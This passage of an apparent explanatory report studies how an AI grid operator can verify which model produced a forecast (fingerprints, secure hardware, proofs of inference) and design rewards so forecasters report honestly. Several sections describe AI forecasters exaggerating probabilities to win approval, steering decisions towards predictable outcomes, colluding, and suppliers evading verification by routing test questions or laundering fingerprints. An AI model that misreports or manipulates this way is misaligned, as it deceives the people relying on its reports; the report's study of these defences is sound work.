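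The clearest measurements of whether suppliers run the model they promise come from tests of resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models without documenting where they send the requests. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and tested 24 endpoints at three of them. Eleven endpoints (46%) failed a test that identifies a model from its answers to specially designed prompts. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right about 84% of the time through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the identification test provides evidence of which model ran but doesn't prove it. The 46% is also based on only three unofficial resellers, so it isn't an estimate for suppliers in general.

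A buyer who sees only text has trouble detecting when a supplier has carefully substituted another model for the promised one. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell models from their quantized versions, the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of many answers did better on some large models, but it lost its power to detect the substitute when only 20% of the answers came from it. A dishonest supplier can also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the promised model.

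Newer tests are more sensitive. *API-TAIL* (2026) distinguishes honest changes of settings, which shift all of a model's answers together, from a substitute model, whose individual answers stay unusual for the advertised model. *KBF* (2026) asks questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where a cheaper model often answers differently, and compares the service's answers with those from the developer's own service. The grid AI can't make that comparison if only one company sells the forecaster. Both tests look for a pattern over many answers, so they can give the grid AI a reason to lower t but can't establish which model produced the 4% forecast for tomorrow.

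### Commitments that fix a forecast in advance

The simplest cryptographic tool stops a supplier from secretly rewriting its record. A hash function turns any text into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find a second text that gives the same string. The supplier writes down the question, the date and the 4% forecast, adds a long random number, and publishes a digitally signed hash of the text, while an independent service records the time. After the outcome, the supplier reveals the text, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the forecast hasn't changed. Without the random number, a reader could try all 101 whole-number percentages in the text and discover the forecast early by finding the one that gives the published hash.

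Commitments are useful when a new supplier shows the grid AI a record from other customers. The grid AI doesn't need them for forecasts that it received and stored itself.

A supplier can still commit to several forecasts and reveal only the best. Suppose it commits to both 4% and 36% every evening and reveals whichever looks better the next day. With shortfalls on 20% of days, its average Brier score is

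0.8 × 0.0016 + 0.2 × 0.4096 ≈ 0.083.

The calibrated forecaster scores 0.134, so a supplier that knows nothing would appear to beat it easily. To prevent this, the supplier can announce that it will make exactly one commitment a day, and buyers can give the worst possible score to any forecast it doesn't reveal.

Suppliers can also publish a hash of a model's weights, which commits them to that model without revealing it. The supplier could then sign a statement that this model produced the 4%. But Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that such a statement comes from the party whose cheating the buyer wants to detect.

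### Rerunning a sample of forecasts

Someone can test the supplier's statement by running the model again. The grid AI can do this itself only if the weights are public. Otherwise it needs an auditor whom the supplier trusts with them. The auditor confirms that the weights match the published hash, enters the same input and compares the outputs.

Rerunning a computation often gives a different answer even when the provider ran it as promised. AI models mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if the computer adds from the left, because it rounds 100.4 down each time, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. The order can change with the software and with how many requests the computer handles together. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, notes that changing one token,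 meaning a word or part of a word, alters every later token. Cai and colleagues compared outputs from several commercial services with outputs from the same models on their own machines, using 100 prompts and no random sampling, and found that they never matched exactly.

If a rerun gives 6% instead of 4%, the supplier may still be honest, because a small difference early in the text can spread to the rest. *DiFR* (2025) presents a comparison called Token-DiFR that tolerates such differences. The auditor uses the supplier's random seed and checks each token of the supplier's text against the one the promised model would choose at that point, so an early difference doesn't affect later checks. Reliable detection takes a batch of 5,000–10,000 tokens. At 500 tokens per forecast, that means 10–20 forecasts, and the result applies to the batch, not to any single forecast.

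Checking only a random sample saves money. Suppose the auditor reruns a share s of the forecasts, the supplier substitutes another model for a share f, and the supplier can't predict which forecasts the auditor will choose. Each forecast then has a chance sf of being both substituted and rerun. If a rerun always exposes a substitute, the chance of catching at least one in n forecasts is

1 − (1 − sf)ⁿ.

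If an auditor reruns 10% of forecasts at random and the supplier has substituted 20% of them, each forecast has a 2% chance of exposing the supplier. The chance of catching the supplier is then 45% after 30 forecasts and 91% after 120. If reruns detect only half of the substitutes, the chance after 120 forecasts drops to 70%. An auditor that wrongly flags 5% of honest forecasts would have a 46% chance of accusing an honest supplier at least once in the 12 reruns expected from 120 forecasts.

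Random sampling is unlikely to catch a supplier that cheats on one day when a mistake would be expensive. If the supplier substitutes only one of 120 forecasts, the chance of catching it is 10%. The grid AI can therefore always order a rerun when a mistake would be unusually costly, provided the result arrives in time.

### Fingerprints of a model's internal activity

The intermediate values a model computes identify the model much better than its answer does. In a method called TOPLOC, the supplier sends a compact fingerprint of some of these values along with the text. An auditor with the same weights runs the finished text through the model and checks whether the resulting values match the fingerprint, allowing for rounding differences. Checking is much faster than generating the text because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once.

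*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how developers used TOPLOC while training a reasoning model on computers they didn't control. Checking a batch of text was up to 100 times as fast as generating it. Contributors earned rewards for valid batches and penalties for invalid ones. They didn't know which batches the checkers would sample, so they had a reason to be honest about all of them.

*DiFR* offers its own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, which can detect errors as small as slight quantization from as few as one token, so it could work on a forecast that consists only of a number. It also doesn't need the supplier's random seed.

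A fingerprint alone doesn't rule out what Song calls laundering, in which a cheap model writes the text and the promised model then processes it to produce a genuine fingerprint. The auditor therefore also has to check that the promised model would have chosen those tokens. *DiFR* recommends combining its two methods partly for this reason. Song's broader objection is that customers of closed models can't check fingerprints themselves, because they have neither the weights nor the hidden parts of the prompt.

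*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that lets a client check a run without having the model's weights. The supplier commits to every internal value of the run, and the client asks it to reveal a few values along a random path through the network. The client then checks that these values are consistent with each other and with the commitments. For Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4 milliseconds. The method offers less security than a full cryptographic proof because it assumes that different models produce clearly different internal values.

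If the weights are public, *Maverick* (2026) lets the client check the server's arithmetic with very little work. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying a matrix of weights W by a vector x. The client picks a secret random vector e and computes eW once. When the server later returns y as the product Wx, the client checks that

e · y = (eW) · x.

Suppose W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), x is (1, 1) and e is (2, 5). Then eW is (17, 24), and the right side, eW times x, is 41. The correct answer, y = (3, 7), also gives 41 on the left, where e is multiplied by y, while a false answer of (4, 7) gives 43. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and columns, the check takes about 10,000 multiplications instead of 25 million. The server does no extra work, but the client must have the weights at the start to compute eW and must take part in every step of the run. The grid AI couldn't use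 this method with a supplier that keeps its weights private.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation lets a customer check a closed model without an auditor. The supplier runs the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a computer that the operator's other software can't read or alter. When the program starts, the hardware computes a hash of it. The grid AI sends a fresh random number, and the hardware uses a key certified by the chip maker to sign the number and the hash together. The grid AI checks the signature and compares the hash with the one auditors published for the approved program. The signed statement or the program itself must also specify a hash of the weights, or the supplier could load a different model into the approved program.

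Attestation has little effect on speed. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, with and without the protection. Protection reduced output by 15% when the chip handled one request at a time. When it handled 64 at once, as on a busy service, protection reduced output by less than 3% and delayed the first token by 16%, from 68 to 79 milliseconds.

The grid AI has to trust the chip maker instead of the supplier. According to Song, this means trusting the maker's signing keys, its built-in software and its defences against side channels (leaks through timing or power use). The supplier also physically holds the machine, and could forge a statement about any program if it extracted the chip's signing key. Attestation is unavailable on some AI chips, including Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

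Even a genuine attestation can cover a program with security flaws. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a campaign in which a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI services and watched for anyone using them. OpenRouter, which routes requests to many services, disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs only TEE-based services. The incident involved leaked prompts, not substituted models, and three providers are a small sample. Still, the grid AI should check who has reviewed the approved program as well as whether the hash matches.

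### Proofs of inference

A proof of inference requires no trust in a chip maker or an auditor. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the basic arrangement, in which a supplier commits to a model and then proves that this model produced each response.

To build the proof, the supplier turns the run into a huge set of equations between whole numbers and commits to all the values in them. Checking every equation would take as much work as running the model, so the verifier checks random combinations of them, much as in *Maverick*. A combination that includes a false equation almost certainly fails. The random numbers come from a hash of the commitments, so the supplier can't choose them and the verifier doesn't need to take part. In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier learns that the equations hold but nothing about the weights.

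The first such system for large language models, zkLLM, appeared in 2024 and could handle models with up to 13 billion parameters. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presented a successor that, according to Solberg, can prove a run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so that many machines can share the work, and checks a 12-layer model in about 22 milliseconds. Anthropic's FlashProve and Solberg's Sable, both from November 2026, work with much larger models.

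| System | Model tested | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | 59 seconds for one token after a 1,024-token prompt | 18.8 MB | 17–21 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | 19 seconds | No |

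The proofs cover different amounts of text, so the times aren't directly comparable. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary use, and about 94 times under the heaviest load tested. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same model in Solberg's own software. Solberg estimates the cost at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request at public GPU prices. That is far less than the $1,000 a check is worth to the grid AI when the chance of an unskilled substitute is 1%, so price is not the main obstacle.

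A proof may not cover the whole reply. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks only the single token that follows a given text, so it would still be valid if a cheaper model wrote the reasoning and the promised model added only the final number. FlashProve can also check every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. Sable checks the whole reply, including any random sampling, but each proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model.

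The length of the text is another limit. Solberg tested Sable on up to 16,384 tokens, and a startup called Attestable has a similar limit, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. A forecaster that reads 212 sources, as FutureSearch did, processes far more text than that. Its supplier might be able to prove that it ran the last step of the forecast as promised, but not the research behind it.

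Floating-point results vary from run to run, so FlashProve and Sable prove the computation of a modified model that uses only whole numbers. On ordinary text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Its versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a knowledge test and a mathematics test. The forecaster's track record should therefore come from the whole-number version. If it came from the original, the grid AI would be relying on a different model from the one that was tested, which is a milder form of the problem the proof was meant to solve.

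Song's system, FlashProve-Next, keeps the original floating-point model. It proves only a random sample of the steps and accepts small rounding differences in each. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, k samples catch it with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. At σ = 50%, 105 samples miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. So many samples are needed because a dishonest supplier can keep generating proofs until one passes. With 105 samples, even 2⁶⁴ attempts would succeed with a probability below 2⁻⁴⁰.

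A supplier can still pass after skipping just under half of the computation. Lowering this limit, σ, to 10% requires 691 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work. Song argues that the usual ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, make far more than half of the computation wrong. The system is at an early stage, and the most complete test took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

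The software may contain errors too. FlashProve's developers used the proof assistant Lean to prove that their protocol is secure. But according to Pogorelec, they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, and nobody has formally verified the program that generates the proofs.

### What a valid proof establishes

Solberg writes the statement being proved as y = F(W, x, r), where F is the program, W the committed weights, x the input, r the random seed and y the output. For the grid AI, the statement means that the promised model gives 4% for this input and seed, not that the chance of a shortfall is 4%.

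The input may be false or incomplete. If the supplier gives the model an outdated list of power stations, the proof will still be valid, but the forecast will be wrong. Song explicitly excludes the truth of results from outside tools, such as web searches. The grid AI can reduce this risk by asking for the input along with the proof, or by requiring data that the original source has signed, such as a weather agency's measurements.

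A proof also does not show that the model forecasts well. The proof is just as valid when the model is overconfident or when someone has trained it to understate shortfalls.

The supplier may also have run the model many times and sent only the answer it preferred. If the promised model gives 4% in one run out of ten and 12% in the others, a supplier that wants the grid to go without reserve needs ten attempts on average to get a 4% forecast that it can prove came from that model. Sable counters this by deriving the random seed from a number that the client supplies. The client must also fix the input, or the supplier could reword the question until it got the answer it wanted.

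### Claims that carry their own certificate

For some claims, the receiver can check the answer without knowing how the model found it. Suppose a model outputs 18 as the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, along with the equation 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. The receiver can check the equation and confirm that 18 divides both numbers. Any other common divisor must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which is 18, so none can be larger. This certificate proves the answer is correct even if the model is unreliable, dishonest or not the one that was promised.

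Interactive proofs extend this idea to claims without a short certificate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes them as a contest in which a weaker verifier questions a powerful prover before deciding whether to accept its claim. A good protocol is complete, meaning the verifier accepts true claims from an honest prover, and sound, meaning any prover has at most a small probability of getting a false claim accepted.

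In a classic example, a prover tells a colour-blind verifier that two balls have different colours. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks the prover whether they were swapped. If the balls are the same colour, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince the verifier that the colours differ, even though the verifier can't see them.

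Amit and colleagues applied this to AI in 2024 by proposing self-proving models, which are trained to convince a fixed verifier that each of their answers is correct. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that people have to design the verifier and its procedure by hand, and studies verifiers that are trained for their role instead. Where a hand-designed verifier exists, it suits a grid AI better because ordinary code can run it exactly.

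The forecast of a 4% chance of a shortfall has no such certificate. When the grid AI has to decide, the shortfall hasn't happened, and no calculation from today's facts can determine whether it will.

Parts of the forecast may still be provable. Suppose a published simulation of the grid runs 10,000 possible versions of tomorrow, and 400 of them end in a shortfall. A proof can establish that the simulation used the agreed weather data and that the count is 400. But the grid AI has to judge from past outcomes whether real days behave like the simulated ones.

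## Rewarding the forecaster so that honest reports pay

The grid AI can tie the forecaster's reward to accuracy to try to make it unprofitable for anyone to train the model to understate shortfalls. A proper scoring rule is enough if the forecaster gains nothing else from its report. It may not be enough here, because the grid also uses the report to decide whether to buy reserve power, and some forecasts change the events they predict.

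### What can serve as a reward

The most direct way to reward an AI forecaster is through training. The developer scores each forecast once the outcome is known, then adjusts the model's weights so that it would score better next time. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers already train language models with the logarithmic score, applied to the text the model has to predict.

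A fee goes to the supplier, not the model, but it can still affect the forecasts because the supplier decides how to train the model and which version to sell. The prospect of repeat business can affect them in much the same way.

These rewards can shape a model even if it isn't motivated by money. If buyers keep the suppliers with the best scores, they will favour any model that gets good scores by influencing decisions, even if nobody designed it to do that. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists this kind of selection among several routes to manipulation. A model might also search for the prediction with the highest expected score, or learn from historical data and then keep maximizing its score where its predictions have effects. A receiver that controls none of these rewards can only judge the forecaster's motives.

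### When the forecaster gains from the decision

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who must choose between holding a ceremony in a park and renting a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

The grid AI has the same problem if the supplier's owner makes money when the grid goes without reserve. Suppose the grid AI pays a fixed fee minus $10,000 times the Brier score, and the supplier believes the chance of a shortfall is 15%. A report just under 10% would persuade the grid AI not to buy reserve. The lie costs the supplier only $10,000 × (0.15 − 0.10)² = $25 on average, so it is profitable if the owner gains more than that from the decision. The lie costs the grid an extra $50,000 on average.

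Boutilier proposes deducting from the fee whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. If the supplier's owner makes $1,000 whenever the grid goes without reserve, the grid AI pays the supplier $1,000 less on those days, so the supplier and its owner together profit only from accuracy. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty the best policy is a proper score minus the forecaster's gain from the decision. The grid AI doesn't have to reveal its break-even probability, because it can promise to deduct that gain whichever decision it makes. Keeping the probability secret without making the deduction would weaken the incentive to lie but not remove it.

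The fixed fee must also be high enough that the supplier wants to take part. If the grid's and the supplier's interests conflict directly, the grid may have to pay as much as the supplier's whole stake. Boutilier therefore recommends forecasters whose interests match the receiver's, or whose stake is small compared with the receiver's.

If the grid AI knows the stake only to within $25 and always deducts, say, the middle of its range, the supplier can gain at most $25 by lying. With the fee above, lying is then worthwhile only when the supplier's belief is within five percentage points of the 10% threshold, so a supplier that believes 36% would still report 36%. The method does not protect against a stake that the owner has concealed.

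### A bar that allows for exaggeration

The receiver can't always deduct the stake. The developer may have fixed the model's reward in training, or the model may have no budget to deduct it from. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies a receiver that can only choose which reports to accept.

In one model, an AI agent seeks permission to take an action. It believes the action will succeed with probability p, but it can report a different probability r. Its reward gives accuracy a weight of β and adds γ if the action is approved. Under the Brier score, reporting r instead of p lowers its reward by β(r − p)² on average. The agent will exaggerate to win approval whenever this loss is less than γ.

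In the grid example, the action is going without reserve, and success means no shortfall. Going without reserve is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 90%. Suppose γ/β is 0.0036, which corresponds to a stake of $36 under the fee described above. The forecaster is then willing to exaggerate by up to √0.0036, or six percentage points. If the grid AI approved every report of at least 90%, a forecaster that believed the chance was 84% would report 90%, and the grid would go without reserve with a 16% risk of a shortfall.

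Lovén and Tarkoma show that the receiver can solve this by raising the bar by the amount of the exaggeration:

bar = break-even success probability + √(γ/β) = 0.90 + 0.06 = 0.96.

They call this bar the reserve, after an auction's reserve price, so "reserve report" does not refer to reserve power. In terms of risk, the grid AI goes without reserve power only if the forecaster reports a shortfall risk of 4% or less.

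| Believed chance of no shortfall | Pretending cost of reporting 96%, divided by β | Value of approval, divided by β | Report | Grid's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.0064 | 0.0036 | 88% | Buy reserve |
| 92% | 0.0016 | 0.0036 | 96% | No reserve |
| 97% | No need to pretend | 0.0036 | 97% | No reserve |

A forecaster that believes 92% inflates its report to 96%, and the grid AI rightly approves, because the true risk of 8% is below the 10% threshold. A forecaster that believes 88% would lose more in accuracy by inflating its report than it would gain from approval, so it reports honestly and the grid buys reserve. At exactly 90%, the forecaster is indifferent between inflating its report and reporting honestly.

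A report of 4% risk from this forecaster therefore means a risk anywhere from 4% to 10%. That is enough to decide whether to buy reserve, but the grid AI shouldn't average the number with other suppliers' forecasts or use it to calculate an expected loss. If shortfalls followed 7% of these reports, the bar would still be working. Lovén and Tarkoma describe a similar case of a clinician who reads an inflated triage score without knowing about the bar.

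The forecaster exaggerates because of the grid AI's approval rule. If the chance of approval rose linearly with the report, every forecaster would exaggerate by the same amount under the Brier score, and the grid AI could subtract it. But such a rule can't approve every good case and refuse every bad one. With Boutilier's deduction, the forecaster would report the 8% risk honestly, though the grid AI would make the same decision.

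Instead of using a sudden cut-off, the grid AI could approve at random, with a probability that rises steadily from zero at 93% to one at 96%, and still sort the forecasters correctly. A gentler slope would lead to some mistakes, but for small shortfalls in steepness the loss grows only with the cube of the shortfall.

To set the bar, the grid AI needs to know its break-even probability, the scoring rule and the ratio γ/β, but not how often the forecaster holds each belief. The scoring rule matters because the square-root formula holds only for the Brier score. With the logarithmic score and the same ratio, the bar would be about 92.4%.

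The ratio γ/β is the hardest of these to know, since it depends on how the developer trained the forecaster or on what its owner earns. If the grid AI sets the bar at 96% but the ratio is actually 0.01, forecasters will exaggerate by up to ten points and win approval at risks of up to 14%. If the ratio is 0.0004, they will exaggerate by only two points, and the grid will needlessly buy reserve when the risk is between 6% and 10%. The grid AI would take a long time to detect either mistake from outcomes, since detecting even a four-point exaggeration takes on the order of 600 forecasts. A cluster of reports exactly at the bar would be an earlier sign that the forecaster is exaggerating.

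The method also fails if the reward for approval, γ, is too large. A forecaster can't report more than 100%, so under the Brier score the expected penalty for exaggerating at the break-even point can't exceed β × (1 − 0.90)², or 0.01β. If γ/β is 0.04, a forecaster that believes the probability is above 80% will claim 100% if approval requires it, so no bar can separate the good cases from the bad.

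The grid AI could then approve reports of 100% only a quarter of the time. This cuts the value of claiming 100% to 0.01β, so only forecasters whose own estimate is 90% or more still claim it. The sorting is correct again, but the grid gets only a quarter of the savings. Another option is the logarithmic score, which gives a false report of 100% an infinite expected penalty, so a suitable bar always exists. The developer can also give accuracy more weight in training.

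With the $10,000 fee scale, no bar works under the Brier score once the stake exceeds $100. If the owner stood to gain $10,000, the scale would have to be at least $1,000,000, and an honest 4% forecast followed by a shortfall would cost the supplier over $900,000. Few suppliers would accept that risk to sell forecasts that save the grid $30,000 a day. The bar is more practical when a developer can set the weights in training, or when the forecaster has only a small interest in the decision.

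Lovén and Tarkoma's model covers a single decision. If a forecaster is used repeatedly, the threat of losing its permission to act could reduce what it gains from exaggerating, but Lovén and Tarkoma leave open how much this would help.

### When the decision hides a wrong forecast

Some decisions leave a forecast untested. Suppose that on a very bad day the grid operator can either import power, with a 20% chance of a shortfall, or restart an unreliable old power station, with a 95% chance of a shortfall. The forecaster's only stake in the choice is its Brier score.

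An honest forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.16 if the grid AI imports power and a better score, 0.0475, if it restarts the old station, because near-certain failure is easier to predict. The forecaster can therefore improve its score by falsely claiming that imports carry a 99% risk. The grid AI then restarts the station, so the 95% forecast for the station scores well and the false forecast for imports is never tested. Hudson mentions killing a person as the most extreme version of this incentive, since a dead person is much more predictable than a living one.

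Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that this problem is general. If the receiver always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the receiver picks the best action. A forecaster may also lie to steer the receiver toward an option where its knowledge will earn a reward. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. An expert agrees with the market's forecast for wind but knows that the forecast for solar is too optimistic. The expert is paid only for improving a forecast that the company tests by investing, so it falsely claims that wind will fail. The company invests in solar, the worse option, and the expert is paid for correcting the solar forecast.

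Chen and colleagues show that the receiver can make honesty optimal by giving every action some chance of being chosen and dividing the score by that chance. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. If any question might be the one, and the less likely ones count for more, students have no reason to neglect any of them. The grid AI could import power with a 98% chance and restart the station with a 2% chance, dividing the forecaster's Brier score by 0.98 or 0.02. The expected total is

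0.98 × (import score / 0.98) + 0.02 × (station score / 0.02) = import score + station score.

The forecaster now gets the same expected score as if the grid AI tested both forecasts, so steering the decision gains it nothing.

The drawback is that the grid sometimes chooses the worse option on purpose. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) also identifies this inefficiency and looks for a way to avoid it. Here, a 2% chance of restarting the station adds $15,000 to the average cost. A 0.1% chance would add only $750, but the grid AI would have to multiply the station score by 1,000. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a terrible action at random, and that training a model on very rare actions takes huge amounts of data.

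If the receiver can put a value on outcomes, it can pay for results instead. Suppose the supplier's fee falls by 1% of the grid's losses. The supplier then wants the grid to import power, and the grid AI doesn't need to randomize. But any forecasts that lead to this choice earn the same fee, so the supplier has no incentive to report 20% rather than 5% or 50%.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) fixes this by adding an accuracy bonus too small to affect the choice. The options differ by $750,000 in average losses, which changes the supplier's fee by $7,500, so a bonus that never exceeds $7,500 can't make steering the choice worthwhile. The grid AI must have a rough estimate of the difference between the options in advance. The bonus applies only to the action the grid takes, so the forecast for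 the other action may still be wrong.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Some forecasts affect the outcome directly. Suppose the forecaster publishes its forecast, and customers use less power when the stated risk is high. The true risk is 30% if it forecasts 0%, and falls by half a percentage point for each point it forecasts:

true risk = 30% − forecast / 2.

A forecast of 20% leads to a true risk of 20%, so it is a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is correct after people have reacted to it. But the forecaster gets its best expected Brier score by forecasting 27.5%, which lowers the true risk to 16.25%. That forecast has an expected score of 0.149, compared with 0.16 at the fixed point (lower is better). The less accurate forecast scores better because it makes the outcome more predictable.

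In this case, the exaggeration prevents some shortfalls, but a forecaster could also do harm for the same reason. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. A high forecast makes customers more likely to withdraw their money, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. Forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer 10%, even though the bank is fairly safe at that forecast and a run is nearly certain at 90%.

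Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. They also show that, for a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, its error is at most the forecast's distance from 50% multiplied by the strength of its influence. In the grid example, this limit is 22.5 × 0.5 = 11.25 percentage points, which is exactly the gap between the forecast of 27.5% and the resulting probability of 16.25%.

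For events with two outcomes, a different score can make this error as small as desired, as long as the receiver knows a limit on the forecast's influence. But such a score must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might predict well near 67% and badly near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the report that scored best under the Brier score was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the resulting probabilities.

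Audits can reduce misreporting. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) considers forecasts that pull the true probability towards themselves. If the risk starts at 20% and moves a tenth of the way towards the forecast, the forecaster's best report under the Brier score is 16.25%. Adding an audit penalty equal to the square of the misreport raises the best report to 18.3%. Replacing the Brier score with a flat fee minus the audit penalty would raise it to 20%. But the auditor would need some idea of the true probability, and Chan leaves open how to impose the penalty on an algorithm.

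Developers can avoid the problem in training by treating past outcomes as fixed. The model learns to predict what happened after its last forecast, but gets no credit for influencing it. In the grid example, a first forecast of 0% leads to a risk of 30%, so the next forecast is 30%. Later forecasts are 15%, 22.5% and 18.75%, and they converge on 20%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several training methods of this kind lead to fixed points under suitable conditions. Which fixed point the model reaches depends on where it starts, so it could still settle on 90% in the bank example.

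Another option is to use conditional forecasts. Boeken and colleagues imagine policymakers who impose social distancing whenever a forecast makes a large Covid-19 outbreak more likely than not. If distancing always prevents the outbreak and the outbreak always happens without it, any single probability the forecaster gives will be wrong. But the forecaster can correctly predict an outbreak without distancing and no outbreak with it. This works only if the conditions cover every way the forecast affects the outcome. If the public also reacts to the forecast, a condition about government policy isn't enough.

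The forecaster can now be right, but it may again steer the decision towards the action with the more predictable result. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores can't prevent this in general, and they propose removing the reward for predictability from the score. If q is the true probability and f the forecast, the expected Brier score is the sum of the forecast's error, (q − f)², and the outcome's unpredictability, q(1 − q). Steering lowers only the unpredictability, so the receiver should score only the error.

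The receiver can estimate this error from repeated outcomes. If a forecaster gives 20% for imports and shortfalls follow on 20 of 50 such days, the observed rate is 40%. The estimated error is

(0.40 − 0.20)² − 0.40 × 0.60 / 49 ≈ 0.035,

where the subtraction corrects for luck in the 50 outcomes. The forecaster no longer gains by pushing the grid towards the old station. But it also loses nothing by lying about an action that the grid never takes, and the method can't score a one-off decision because it needs at least two comparable outcomes for each action taken.

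### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters. Each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. If one forecaster steers the grid towards a more predictable outcome, the others become more accurate too, so its score does not improve.

The receiver also needs a rule for handling disagreement. One rule is to use the most favourable forecast for each action and take the action that then looks best. Suppose one forecaster claims that imports carry a 99% risk, while the other honestly reports 20%. The grid AI imports power, and the liar's expected Brier score is 0.62 worse than its rival's. If a forecaster instead falsely reports that the old station is safe, the grid AI restarts it, and the honest rival again has the better expected score. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium,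 where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, the receiver takes the best action and gets honest forecasts for it.

With two forecasters, the receiver can also average the forecasts if it ranks risky options according to expected-utility theory. With more than two, averaging works if forecasters can cooperate to expose a false report, or if the receiver occasionally leaves one out at random. The receiver can get honest forecasts for other actions by sometimes taking them. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this never requires it to risk actions it considers unacceptable. Hudson also proves that among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum ones create this incentive for honesty, so developers shouldn't expect other scoring schemes to produce it by accident.

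Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded the networks for influencing a simulated user's choice. With ordinary scoring, the networks became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all the actions, and the user's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and the user's results both kept rising.

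In another test, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Training in which two differing predictions from the same network competed for a zero-sum reward reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it. These results show the incentive can work in training, but the networks were far simpler than a modern forecaster, and nobody had given them a stake in the decision.

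The proofs also assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities, but real suppliers have different information from one another. If only one supplier knows that an import cable is out of service, a grid AI that relies on the most favourable forecast will ignore that supplier's warning. Averaging the forecasts would give the warning some weight, but Hudson's guarantee still wouldn't apply.

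The forecasters could also collude. If both report a 99% risk for imports, the grid AI restarts the old station and each scores zero, the same as if both had been honest. Either could score higher by breaking the agreement and reporting 20%, so rival suppliers who care only about their scores have an incentive to expose the lie. That incentive might be missing if the suppliers share an owner, or if the forecasters are copies of one model that reason alike. If the owner profits from shortfalls, the lie earns the owner money without lowering the forecasters' scores.

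## Deciding when the forecaster may be lying

Deducting the forecaster's gain, or setting a higher standard for its reports, works only if the grid AI has a rough estimate of that gain. An owner that secretly profits from shortfalls won't disclose the profit, so the grid AI may have to act on a 4% forecast that could be a lie.

### How much suspicion justifies buying reserve

Suppose a lie would hide an 80% chance of a shortfall. Let λ be the probability that the 4% report is a lie. The overall risk is then

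0.80λ + 0.04(1 − λ) = 0.04 + 0.76λ,

which is above 10% when λ is above about 7.9%. A small suspicion is enough because the two possible mistakes differ so much in cost. Buying reserve after an honest 4% forecast wastes $60,000 on average, while going without it after this lie costs an extra $700,000.

| Risk that the lie would hide | Chance of a lie above which the grid AI should buy reserve |
|---|---|
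| 20% | 37.5% |
| 36% | 18.8% |
| 80% | 7.9% |
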